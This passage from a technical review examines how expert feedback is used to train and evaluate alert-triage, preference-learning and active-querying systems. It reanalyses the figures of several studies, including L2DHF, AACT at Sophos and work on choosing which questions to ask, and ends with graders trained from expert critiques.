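Jalalvand and colleagues simulated twelve weeks (2,016 hours) of round-the-clock work, with an average of 400 alerts an hour. They assumed that an analyst spends 80% of the time, or 48 minutes an hour, reviewing alerts. The alerts came from two public datasets of network traffic with labelled attacks, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017.

| | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
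| Alerts received | 806,977 | 808,650 |
| Normal alerts withheld from the agent | 717,171 | 0 |
| Handled while the analyst had time left | 75,478 | 77,424 |
| Left over when time ran out | 14,328 | 731,226 |
| Average deferrals per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Classifier's accuracy on critical alerts | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| L2DHF's accuracy on the critical alerts it handled | 97.7% | 100% |
| Classifier's accuracy on all attack alerts | 93.7% | 76.7% |
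| L2DHF's accuracy on the attack alerts it handled | 98.9% | 99.6% |

The researchers also tested a simpler rule that defers an alert whenever fewer than three of the four models agree on its priority. Its accuracy on the critical alerts it handled was only 86.4% on UNSW-NB15 and 60% on CICIDS2017. A version of the agent without a classifier was accurate on the alerts it handled but left 84% to 94% of alerts without a priority.

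On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF left an average of 17 alerts an hour unhandled in the first 500 hours and none in the last 500. Deferrals fell from 16 to 10 an hour over the same period. Jalalvand and colleagues attribute the decline to learning, but the agent was also taking fewer random actions by then, which would have reduced deferrals even if it had learned nothing.

L2DHF never caught up on CICIDS2017. About 90% of the alerts, or 363 an hour, kept the classifier's priority, and deferrals stayed at 13 an hour. Accuracy over the whole stream rose only from 92.9% to about 93.4%, assuming the classifier was as accurate on the leftover alerts as it was on average. The same calculation gives about 96% for the simpler rule, because it did better on normal alerts. L2DHF was more accurate on attack alerts, which matter more, at about 85%, compared with 79% for the simpler rule and 77% for the classifier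 alone.

Sorting may explain most of the perfect score on critical alerts, since the ones L2DHF handled could be largely those the classifier had already rated correctly. The classifier correctly rated 62.4% of the 553 critical alerts in CICIDS2017, or about 345. L2DHF handled 348 and left 205. The system sorts alerts by the classifier's priority, so a critical alert that the classifier has rated normal goes to the back of the queue, where time is most likely to run out. Jalalvand and colleagues counted 21 critical alerts that the classifier had misjudged, and it had rated all of them normal.

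The close match between 345 and 348 may be a coincidence. This can't be determined from the published figures, because the researchers assumed the classifier's average accuracy for the leftover alerts instead of measuring it. Under that assumption, the share of all critical alerts with the right priority rises from 62% to 86%, but it barely rises if the leftover critical alerts were the misjudged ones.

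The reported 100% reduction in misjudged critical alerts has a similar weakness. The classifier made roughly 208 mistakes over the whole stream, and the 21 attributed to it in the comparison are a tenth of that. The figure appears to be the total scaled down to match the tenth of alerts that L2DHF handled, rather than a count of the classifier's errors on those same alerts.

Jalalvand and colleagues suggest withholding normal alerts from the agent on CICIDS2017 too, so that the analyst has more time for serious ones. Nobody knows in advance which alerts are truly normal, so the system would have to rely on the classifier's ratings. It would then also withhold the critical alerts that the classifier had wrongly rated normal.

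### How much of the gain is built in?

In the experiment, every alert the agent deferred received its stored correct label. Deferred alerts therefore counted as correct whether or not the agent had chosen well which ones to defer, and any system would have become more accurate by deferring more of them.

On UNSW-NB15, 14 deferrals an hour add up to about 28,000 reviews, or 37% of the alerts L2DHF handled. Reviewing the same number of alerts picked at random would have reduced the error rate on attack alerts from 6.3% to about 3.9%. L2DHF reduced it to 1.1%. A little under half of the improvement therefore comes from having a perfect reviewer look at more than a third of the alerts. The rest comes from choosing alerts better than at random and from reusing the stored answers. Jalalvand and colleagues could have separated these effects by testing a system that used the same number of reviews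 in another way, but they didn't.

At least four in five of the analyst's 28,000 reviews confirmed the classifier's priority and changed nothing, because the classifier had misjudged only about 5,700 of the 89,806 attack alerts in that stream. Under the reward table, the average deferral therefore earned at most 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 5, or −2.2 points, so an agent that never deferred would have scored higher. The random actions explain some of these deferrals. The agent also counted expected later rewards, which could have made deferring look better than it was.

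This calculation doesn't apply to CICIDS2017, where the classifier was wrong about nearly a quarter of the attack alerts, so a review was much more likely to find a mistake.

### A year of reviewing in twelve weeks

The simulated analyst is on duty for 2,016 hours and can spend at most 48 minutes of each hour reviewing, so its 26,000 to 28,000 reviews take at most about 1,613 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 50 weeks to cover the 2,016 hours on duty.

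The simulation has a single analyst, but a real centre would need at least five people to cover the post around the clock, and they would sometimes disagree about the same alert. The post would still replace much more work than it involved. At the assumed review times, checking every alert by hand would take about ten analysts on duty at all hours.

The review times are assumptions based on guidance from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, that reviewing an alert takes several minutes. On CICIDS2017, 13 reviews in 48 minutes would average 3.7 minutes each. Turcotte and colleagues report that about 90% of triage times at Sophos, which monitors other organisations' networks, fall between 1 and 16 minutes. At 16 minutes an alert, the hourly budget would cover only three reviews.

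Before the simulation began, building the classifier took 250,000 labelled alerts from each dataset, 175,000 for training and the rest for tuning and testing. These labels came with the datasets at no cost. Even at one minute per label, analysts would need about 4,200 hours to label that many alerts for one dataset, more than twice the twelve-week review budget.

Jalalvand and colleagues say they used stored labels because RLHF needs many interactions and an experiment that occupied analysts for weeks would disrupt their work. They know of only one earlier study that applied RLHF to alert ranking, and it also used stored labels.

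Their reasoning justifies not running a twelve-week trial, which would have occupied one analyst full-time, but it is a weaker reason for using no analysts at all. Analysts could review 300 of the deferred alerts in about 18 hours, at 3.7 minutes each, which would show how often they agree with the stored labels.

Real analysts might disagree with the stored priorities fairly often, because the priorities did not come from analysts. The researchers derived them from scores in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale of severity. For CICIDS2017, they took the scores from a published table and converted them to levels. They also removed the network addresses, so the simulated analyst lacked information that a real one would normally use, such as whether an attack was aimed at a payroll server or a spare laptop.

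### Who gives the feedback in other security studies

In *PACT*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) test what they call "bounded analyst feedback" on a model that screens alerts, but as in L2DHF, the labels come from the datasets rather than from analysts. When the model's scores shift, the system requests labels for a batch of recent alerts. Half are alerts close to the threshold between harmless and malicious, and half are those with the highest scores. The system updates the model once it has at least 32 labels.

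PACT needed far fewer answers. On a stream of 3.4 million security events, 382 labels reduced false alarms from 90,213 to 71,010, or about 50 fewer per label. On a smaller stream, 532 labels reduced false alarms from 4,589 to 2,632, or about four fewer per label. But on the smaller stream, the average share of malicious alerts that the model caught during attack periods also fell, from 82% to 72%, and over the whole stream it missed 45 malicious alerts instead of 41.

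More labels alone didn't help. With 2,000 labels on randomly chosen alerts, collected at fixed intervals, false alarms stayed the same on the smaller stream and rose about twelvefold on the larger one. Updating a model that already works fairly well can therefore make it worse.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information an analyst should look at when investigating an alert. The researchers had no records of real investigations, so they trained reinforcement learning agents to act as analysts and trained the assistant to imitate them. The 13 people in the study tested the assistant rather than teaching it, and only one of them had used an intrusion detection system before.

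Each participant classified four alerts alone, four with the assistant's selection of information, and four with the option of adding more information to that selection. Working alone, they classified 65% correctly (34 of 52) and took an average of 187 seconds per alert. With the selected information, they classified 87% correctly (45 of 52) and took 142 seconds. When they could add information, accuracy fell back to 65%, possibly because this condition always came last or because they lacked the expertise to use what they added. The study suggests that selecting information for analysts could save time on each review, but experienced analysts already know where to look and may benefit less.

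In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) consider a different kind of instruction. Their program defends a simulated network, and its operators may want to put more weight on keeping data secret or on keeping services running. The researchers express each priority as a formula that scores the damage prevented on particular servers. The program then mixes its trained policy with one that favours high-scoring actions:

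$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{priority}}$$

Raising *α* gives the operators' priority more influence without retraining. This could save experts a lot of time, since a person would set a few weights instead of judging thousands of actions. But the experiment starts with the priorities already written as formulas, so it doesn't show whether the formulas would match what operators want.

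| Study | Source of feedback | Amount | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalalvand and colleagues | Stored labels | 26,000–28,000 reviews per dataset | Simulated centre |
| Ndichu and colleagues (PACT) | Stored labels | 382 and 532 labels | Replayed alert streams |
| Singh and colleagues | Simulated analysts in training; 13 people in the user study | 156 human classifications | User study |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Formulas for operators' priorities | No human answers in the scoring | Simulated network |
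| Turcotte and colleagues | Sophos analysts doing their normal work | 474,034 triage decisions | Live service |

Most of the wider literature has a similar gap. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues grades 87 core studies of alert screening by their evidence. Only a small subset were tested in working security centres, and some of those involved analysts.

The datasets also make learning easier than it would be in many centres. Attack alerts make up about 11% of the UNSW-NB15 stream and 20% of the CICIDS2017 stream. The survey cites a large centre where the measured share was 0.01%. At that rate, twelve weeks of 400 alerts an hour would contain about 80 alerts linked to attacks, and an agent that picked 28,000 alerts at random for review would find about three of them. The PACT streams are more realistic, at roughly 1%, but that is still a hundred times the share in the large centre.

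### Decisions that analysts already record

Security analysts produce labels whenever they work through a queue of alerts. They close each alert as harmless or add it to an investigation, and the software records the decision. A system can learn from these records without asking the analysts anything extra.

Turcotte and colleagues built AACT on this principle. It predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts have investigated the same type of alert for the same customer over the past day, week and month. It does the same across all customers, and for the user accounts and machines named in the alert. When analysts start escalating a type of alert, these rates change within about five minutes, which changes the prediction for the next such alert without retraining the model.

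The researchers had 474,034 human decisions from six months of work to train on, about 17 times as many as the simulated analyst made in L2DHF. In tests on past alerts, the system could have closed 34% of them automatically while wrongly closing 1.5% of those that deserved investigation.

Sophos also used AACT in its live service. Over six months, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. It wrongly closed an estimated 1.36% of the alerts that should have gone to an investigation, which the researchers put at less than one a week per customer. In all but two cases, the same incident had set off other alerts that the system did pass on. This is much stronger evidence of practical value than a simulation. However, the researchers work for Sophos or have worked with it on the system, and they judged the system's accuracy against analysts' own decisions.

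Alerts that the system closes automatically get no human label, the same problem that comes with accepting alerts in L2DHF. If the system trained on these closures, it would learn from its mistakes as if they were correct. Turcotte and colleagues therefore remove automatically closed alerts from the training data. They also send analysts a sample of the alerts that the system would have closed, with each type equally represented so that common types don't crowd out rare ones. These reviews provide new labels and the estimate of wrongly closed alerts.

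So even when the labels are free, analysts still have to spend time checking the alerts AACT closes. About 13% of the alerts in the six-month dataset went to an investigation. If the same was true of the 3.1 million live alerts, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 of the 1.9 million it closed, or 0.3%. Analysts would have to review about 10,000 randomly chosen closed alerts to find 30 mistakes.

Routine decisions also have biases that a larger number of records won't fix:

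- **They record what the analyst did.** An analyst who closes an alert may have investigated it and found nothing, or may have had no time to look. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues describes analysts under pressure who silence whole groups of alerts, skim by severity or rely too heavily on a tool's own score. A model trained on their decisions would learn these shortcuts too.
- **Some mistakes stay in the records.** Both of the missed incidents at Sophos resulted from alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly. Customers report most wrong labels, and Sophos corrects them before the next training run. But customers can report only the mistakes they notice, so an attack that nobody discovers remains in the data as a harmless alert.
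- **The system can influence its own labels.** Analysts at Sophos see AACT's score and the main reasons for it next to each alert. If a high score makes them more likely to open an investigation, their decision will appear to confirm the score. Removing automatically closed alerts from the training data doesn't prevent this.
- **The analyst may lack local knowledge.** Staff at an outside security company switch between customers and don't always know what is normal for each business. Their decisions carry that ignorance into the model.

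Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions on which several analysts agree. This would reduce individual mistakes, but it could strengthen a shortcut that the whole team uses. A centre could detect such a shortcut by having a senior analyst review a small random sample of closed alerts, with enough time for each and without seeing the score.

Recorded decisions could also be used to test L2DHF more realistically. A centre that has triaged all its alerts by hand for several months could replay them through the system and answer each deferral with the decision its analysts made at the time. The test would include the analysts' disagreements and mistakes without taking up any of their working hours. The centre would probably have to run the test on its own premises because, as Jalalvand and colleagues note, confidentiality and security rules make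 real alert data hard for researchers to obtain.

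## Can the system ask better questions?

A team whose analyst can review only a few hundred cases will want to pick the ones that improve the system most. In active querying, the system chooses which cases the analyst reviews instead of drawing them at random. This has roughly halved the number of answers needed in some experiments and done no better than random choice in others.

### Which of three questions to ask

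Suppose a security team is training a system to judge which of two alerts is more serious, and an analyst has time to answer one question. The system has four reward models, all trained on the analyst's earlier answers but from different random starting points. Each predicts the chance that the analyst will call the first alert in a pair more serious.

| Pair of alerts | Predictions of the four models | Average |
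|---|---|---|
| A: ransomware, mistyped password | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% |
| B: two almost identical network scans | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% |
| C: sign-in from a new country, blocked virus | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% |

Pair A isn't worth asking about because the answer is almost certain. The answer to pair B is impossible to predict, but it would teach the system nothing, because all four models give each option a 50% chance and so fit either answer equally well.

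The system should ask about pair C, because the answer will show which models to trust. If the analyst picks the sign-in, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the two models that predicted this choice from 50% to 90%. Those two models then largely determine how the system scores other unusual sign-ins, so one answer affects many cases.

### Rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to pick the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. The rule needs only one reward model, in which case it picks the pair with the smallest gap between rewards. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, ask for a label whenever the gap is below 1.5, which means the model gives the higher-scoring answer less than an 82% chance of being preferred. (The inequality in their formula is printed the other way round, but their explanation and query counts fit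 this reading.) The rule's weakness is that it can't distinguish pair B from pair C.

Measuring disagreement between several reward models solves this problem. If *p*ₖ is the prediction of model *k*, *p̄* is the average and *K* is the number of models, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The variance is 0.16 for pair C and 0 for the other two. Asghari and colleagues use this rule with 100 small networks that share one language model. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs, and the system asks about the pair with the highest variance. One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The variance was lowest for a pair of responses that both classified the comment as positive, and highest for a pair in which one classified it as positive and the other as neutral.

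Each of the 100 networks adds a trained part to a fixed random part. Training brings the networks' predictions together on the kinds of pairs that someone has judged. On unfamiliar pairs, the random parts keep the predictions apart, so the spread in predictions can show where the system has little evidence.

Expected information gain measures in bits how much an answer should reveal about which model is right:

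$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

Here *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer. For pair C, the average prediction has an uncertainty of 1 bit and each model's own prediction has 0.47, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. For pair B, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the expected gain is zero.

D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, looks at the features of the outputs instead of the predictions. As Liu and colleagues explain, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. If *x* is the list of differences for one pair, the system keeps a matrix

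$$V=\lambda I+\sum x x^{\top}$$

that sums over all the pairs asked about so far, where *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a small starting value. It then picks the pair that most increases the determinant of *V*. A larger determinant means that a smaller range of weights still fits the answers.

Suppose alerts have two features, how important the machine is and how unusual the activity is. The analyst has made three comparisons, each between alerts that differ by 1 in importance and are equally unusual. With *λ* = 1, *V* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 4. Another such comparison would raise it to 5. Comparing two alerts that differ by 1 only in unusualness would raise it to 8, so the system asks the analyst to compare those.

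The full Fisher information matrix would also weight each comparison by how evenly matched the pair is. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave this weight out, which makes *V* easier to update and lets the system choose a whole batch of questions before the expert answers any of them. But the rule may then pick a pair like A, whose answer is known in advance.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward function at random and treats it as true for the next question. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues draw the weights from a bell-shaped distribution,

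$$\tilde\theta\sim\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\ \beta^2V^{-1})$$

where *θ̂* is the current best estimate and *β* sets how widely the draws spread. They train a policy that does well under the drawn weights and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. When the system knows little, the draws differ widely and so do the behaviours it asks about. As answers accumulate, the draws settle around the best estimate. The system therefore spends most of its questions on behaviour that might turn out to be the best, and few on finding out which of two bad outputs is worse.

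*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) combines Thompson sampling with disagreement. The system draws a reward function at random and picks the response that looks best under it. It then chooses a rival using a score that combines how strong the rival looks with how uncertain the result of the comparison is.

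### What selection has saved

Park and Collins (2026) give the clearest estimate of human time in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They simulated 30 users of an assistive robot, such as an exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk. The system tries a setting, measures eight outcomes and asks whether the user prefers the new setting to the previous one. It has to learn both what each setting does to the user and which outcomes the user wants.

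Park and Collins designed a rule for this problem. For each possible setting, the system predicts the outcomes and answers that might follow, and updates its models as if each had happened. It then works out how much it would still have to learn about other settings where the user's preference is unclear, and tries the setting that should leave the least to learn.

The system needed 958 queries to predict preferences with 10% error when it asked random questions, 563 when it chose them by expected information gain, and 413 when it used the new rule. No person took part in the experiment. If each query takes two minutes, as Park and Collins assume, the new rule would save a real user 18.2 hours compared with random questions, but the user would still have to spend 13.8 hours on the device.

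Most of those hours would be spent on close calls. When Park and Collins tested the system only on pairs with larger differences in reward, their rule reached 10% error after about 50 queries, or 100 minutes. A developer who can tolerate mistakes on close calls may therefore save more of the expert's time by accepting those mistakes than by choosing questions well.

Cercola and colleagues tested their method on a language model with only 70 million parameters, and another reward model supplied the answers. After 1,400 answers, their reward model predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for one trained on randomly chosen pairs (averages of three runs). After 3,500 answers, in a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The results for their method are from the best of five settings for the mix of strength and uncertainty, but all five beat random choice in both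 tests.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the baseline did no better with two and a half times as many answers. The problem may be how the baseline was trained rather than its use of random questions. Cercola and colleagues also measured only the reward model's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the language model improved.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues trained a system to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with a program answering the comparisons using the task's true score. They combined Thompson sampling with batches of questions, and tested the batches with and without D-optimal design. The version with D-optimal design scored highest over ten runs and needed significantly fewer questions than the others. But the task is simple, and the program's answers followed the same Bradley–Terry model that the method assumes.

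*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) tested query selection on insulin dosing, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Simulated trainers marked the system's actions as right or wrong, and the system also received the task's ordinary reward. The table shows the share of time during training that three virtual patients had healthy blood glucose.

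| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on the most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Selection helped all three patients, but 70% to 80% of the improvement came from having feedback at all. An extra 5 to 8 percentage points of time in the healthy range would still matter a great deal to a patient.

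### The tenfold claim

Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold saving with a simulated labeller. The earlier studies of active querying that they cite found two- to fivefold savings and covered a narrower range of prompts.

Only part of this saving comes from better questions, because the new method also updated its models throughout. It also added a small positive constant to the training signal, without which performance collapsed partway through training. To isolate the effect of selection, Asghari and colleagues compared the new method with one that updates equally often but asks about random pairs. They write that frequent updating and selection each bring large gains, but they give a figure only for the two together.

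The tenfold figure also comes from a comparison with a weak alternative, collecting every answer in advance. Many developers already collect answers in rounds. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that refitted its models every 25,600 answers, and it did better than collecting everything in advance. A developer who already collects in rounds should expect a smaller saving than tenfold.

The table compares these experiments with the one by Ji and colleagues. None of them had a person answer the system's questions during training.

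| Study | Task | Compared with | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Collins | Adjusting an assistive robot | Random questions | 413 queries instead of 958 | Simulated users |
| Cercola and colleagues | Predicting preferences in chat | Random pairs | 59.7% accuracy instead of 56.1%, with 1,400 answers | Another reward model |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Balancing a pole | Batches without D-optimal design | Higher score with fewer queries | Program using the true score |
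| Erskine and colleagues | Insulin dosing | Feedback on random actions | 5 to 8 points more time in healthy range | Four simulated trainers |
| Asghari and colleagues | General assistant | Answers collected in advance | Under 20,000 answers instead of over 200,000 | Larger reward model |
| Ji and colleagues | General assistant | Using every label | 32,000 labels instead of 62,000 | Stored labels |

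### When random questions do as well

Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation. With all 62,000 labels, it averaged 58.66 on six standard benchmarks, up from 57.29 before training. With 32,000 labels chosen by their uncertainty rule, it averaged 59.01, which looks like a better result from about half the labels.

But Ji and colleagues' system also trained on the other 30,000 pairs, using its own predictions as labels. When they left those pairs out, the average fell to between 58.44 and 58.50, even with 38,000 to 43,000 chosen labels. Ordinary training that stopped after 35,700 unselected labels averaged 58.60. Choosing the questions therefore brought no benefit by itself, and the gain depended on the model's own labels.

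Ordinary training lost only 0.06 points by stopping at 35,700 labels, so a developer could have used over 40% fewer labels just by stopping early. The full method's gain comes from a higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The average of the other five benchmarks fell by about 0.3 points. None of the six benchmarks measures whether people prefer the model's answers.

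Erskine and colleagues found that the benefit of selecting feedback depended on the task. Selected feedback worked about as well as random feedback on Taxi, a game in which the system picks up and delivers passengers, and on a simple version of Frozen Lake, in which the system crosses ice without falling into holes. But when the researchers changed the Frozen Lake map so that every route had to pass through certain gates, the system scored up to 38% higher with selected feedback than with random feedback.

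They suggest that in an open environment, several actions are about equally good, so it hardly matters that the system is uncertain which is best. Resolving the uncertainty is worth much more where one wrong step makes success impossible. The same may be true of alerts. An analyst's choice between two routine scans changes little, but a missed intrusion can't easily be fixed later.

A more sophisticated rule can do worse than random choice. Park and Collins found that choosing queries by expected information gain took fewer queries than choosing them at random when there were few outcomes to learn about, but more at the highest number of outcomes tested. They think the rule tends to choose unusual combinations of outcomes where the system has almost no data. The possible reward functions disagree strongly there, but resolving that disagreement teaches the system little about ordinary cases.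 Cercola and colleagues also note that performance fell on some tasks when Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by disagreement in 2017.

Theory gives a reason for such mixed results. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, a system can learn at the usual rate only if the number of questions it asks keeps growing in proportion to its rounds of practice. Ji and colleagues prove that this number can stop growing if the best output always beats the others by at least some gap Δ. Their upper limit on the number of questions grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the limit. Choosing good questions can therefore save many expert answers when the best output is clearly better than the rest, but may save very few when several outputs are nearly as good.

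Random questions can also be used to measure how well the system works. If an analyst reviews 300 randomly chosen alerts and finds 15 mistakes, the system's error rate is probably around 5%. That estimate would be unreliable if the system had picked the 300 alerts because they were difficult, so a team that uses active querying still has to set aside some random questions for testing.

Choosing questions at random works much less well when the important cases are rare. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is an intrusion, and the system can pick out a suspicious 2% of alerts that contain 80% of the intrusions. An analyst would need to review about 74 of these to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one intrusion, compared with about 3,000 drawn at random from all alerts. But the analyst would never see the other 20% of intrusions, and the system might go on missing them.

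### How selection goes wrong

The system chooses questions by estimating its own uncertainty. If all its reward models share a blind spot, they will agree on the wrong answer and the system won't ask. This is a real risk because researchers usually estimate only part of the uncertainty. Cercola and colleagues calculate it only for the last layer of their reward model, because the whole network would take too much memory and computing. The 100 networks that Asghari and colleagues use all depend on the same language model, so none of them can respond to a detail it fails to represent. Asghari and colleagues list a deeper estimate of uncertainty as future work.

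When Park and Collins left out outcomes that the user cared about, the system's error rose sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. A security system that doesn't record which machines handle payroll would have a similar problem, because no choice of questions could teach it to use information it doesn't have. Asking some questions at random at least gives the team a chance to notice that information is missing.

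Difficult cases can also waste an expert's time. The simple uncertainty rule would keep selecting pair B, where neither alert is more serious. Expected information gain avoids this, but only if the reward models have already learned that either answer is about equally likely. In Park and Collins's simulation, every method needed more queries when answers were noisier, but the relative advantage of active querying grew. This is because the active rules they used separate noise in the answers from uncertainty that more answers can reduce.

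A count of queries also leaves out how long each one takes. Park and Collins allow two minutes for every query. If each chosen question took 2.3 times as long as a random one, the 413 chosen questions would take as many hours as the 958 random ones. That is less likely with an exoskeleton, where trying out a setting takes up much of the time. It could easily happen with security alerts, since ambiguous alerts tend to need more investigation. Experts also make more mistakes on hard cases, which makes each answer less useful.

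The system could account for answering time by dividing the information it expects from each question by the time it expects the answer to take. A question expected to yield 0.53 bits in ten minutes provides 0.053 bits per minute. One expected to yield 0.2 bits in two minutes provides 0.1 bits per minute, so it is the better use of the analyst's time.

Choosing questions in batches can also make them repetitive. If the system picks the 50 alerts with the highest scores, they may all come from the same faulty scanner. The analyst's first answer would settle most of them, but the other 49 would already be in the queue. D-optimal design reduces this repetition by updating *V* after each choice. In the two-feature example, the first comparison of unusualness doubles the determinant, the second multiplies it by 1.5 and the third by 1.33, so each repeat of the same kind of question adds less.

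The version that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use can still select the same pair several times. That made sense in their experiment because the simulated person's answers included new random errors each time. But an analyst who sees the same two alerts again will probably repeat the earlier answer.

Smaller batches keep the questions up to date but make the expert wait more often. Asghari and colleagues' system uses 20,000 answers in batches of 64, which takes about 310 rounds. If each update took five minutes (an illustrative figure), waiting for all of them would take an expert about 26 hours. Cercola and colleagues update after every 200 answers, so their 1,400 answers take only seven rounds.

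Schlaginhaufen and colleagues end a batch once the determinant has grown by a set factor. As the system learns, each new pair adds proportionally less, so the batches tend to get longer. The researchers prove that the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of practice rounds. Several experts can also work through a batch at the same time. For a busy specialist, a method that needs somewhat more answers in a few long sittings may be better than one that needs fewer answers on 310 separate occasions.

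### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can answer, the system also has to decide how much to trust each of them. Erskine and colleagues simulated four trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Their method builds on a rule in which a trainer who is right with probability *C* changes the weight of an action by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta}$$

where Δ is the number of times the trainer called the action right minus the number of times the trainer called it wrong. One approval from the best trainer multiplies the weight by 9, and one from the 60% trainer by 1.5. An approval from the 30% trainer multiplies it by 0.43, so it counts against the action. Someone who is usually wrong can therefore be more useful than someone who is nearly guessing, provided the system knows it.

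The system estimates each trainer's reliability as answers come in. In a simplified Pac-Man game, a version that assumed 80% reliability did badly when the trainer was much less reliable, while the version that estimated reliability did well at every level tested. A version given the correct reliability in advance did best. The system could also learn from the game's score, which helped it judge which trainers were right. Without such a score, it would have to rely mostly on agreement among trainers, and would overrate those who share the same mistake.

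This method weighs answers after they arrive, but it doesn't choose whom to ask or account for what each person costs. At the rates used earlier, a two-minute comparison by a crowd worker costs $0.67 and a 15-minute review by a physician costs $37.50. Suppose crowd workers are right 75% of the time, the physician is right 90% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent. A majority vote of five crowd workers is then right about 90% of the time and costs $3.33, less than a tenth of the physician's fee.

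The calculation fails when crowd workers all lack the same knowledge, such as a medical detail that decides one case in ten. The workers then don't disagree on those cases, so the system has no signal to consult the physician. A physician could find the problem by reviewing 100 random cases, which would cost $3,750. About ten of those cases would depend on the missing detail.

If those cases were easy to recognise, the developer could send them to the physician and leave the rest to the crowd. For 10,000 cases, this would cost about $71,000, including the initial check, compared with $375,000 for having the physician review everything. Both approaches would be right about 90% of the time.

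The choice between a junior and a senior analyst depends on what a mistake costs. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, their costs per answer are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and a mistake costs *L*, the senior analyst is worth asking when

$$(e_1-e_2)\,L>c_2-c_1$$

If the junior analyst is wrong 20% of the time and the senior 5% of the time, and the senior's answer costs $40 more, then asking the senior is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about $267. A mistake about a possible intrusion on an important server would easily cost more than that, but a mistake about most routine alerts would not.

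The formula requires an estimate of each person's error rate on each type of case. Measuring a 20% error rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 answers that someone has checked. Five analysts and ten types of alert would require about 12,300 answers, so a small team would do better to start from what its managers already know about who is good at what.

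## Can one expert answer supervise many outputs?

Suppose an analyst raises the priority of an alert about an unusual sign-in. Her correction fixes only that alert, but if she adds that the account belongs to someone who left the company last month, her reason applies to every later alert about a former employee's account. A system that could use this reason would need fewer corrections.

Researchers have tried to make each expert answer supervise many outputs by using the answers to teach a proxy grader, a language model or reward model that judges the remaining outputs in the expert's place. An ordinary reward model learns from the expert's comparisons between outputs. Newer methods start with a language model that can already criticise outputs, so the expert only has to correct its mistakes and add what it misses. The main objection is that a grader's mistakes affect every output it judges,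 and often only the expert would recognise them.

### A grader that learns from critiques

Ye and Benton tested this idea on two tasks that have no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Larger models stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans. They critiqued each output in detail and then scored it out of 100. The grader began as a copy of the model in training.

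The first step was to train each model directly on the expert's scores to see how much improvement was possible. This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. These gains define the performance gap, so a cheaper method that raised story scores by 19.5 points would recover half of the gap for stories.

One group of methods changes only the grader's instructions:

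1. The expert critiques a sample of the model's latest outputs.
2. The expert compares ten of these critiques with the grader's own attempts and writes a rubric, a scoring guide that covers what the grader missed.
3. The expert writes 20 such rubrics for stories, or 10 for plans. The researchers keep the three that agree best with the expert's scores on 800 to 960 outputs.
4. The model trains for 50 steps against the average score from these three rubrics.
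5. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If the scores have clearly fallen, over-optimisation has begun and the cycle restarts with fresh critiques. Otherwise training continues.

The other group fine-tunes the grader, which means changing its parameters until it writes critiques and scores like the expert's. The grader first learns from thousands of critiques of the untrained model's outputs, then gets a new batch at a fixed interval of 250 to 800 steps.

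| Grader | Task | Expert critiques | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the expert's instructions | Stories | Only to check progress | 8% |
| Untrained, with the expert's instructions | Plans | Only to check progress | 39% |
| Rubric in its instructions | Stories | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% |
| Rubric in its instructions | Plans | About 30 times fewer than direct training | About 35% |
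| Two graded examples for each story topic | Stories | About 5,000 in total | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned, smallest budget | Stories | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% |
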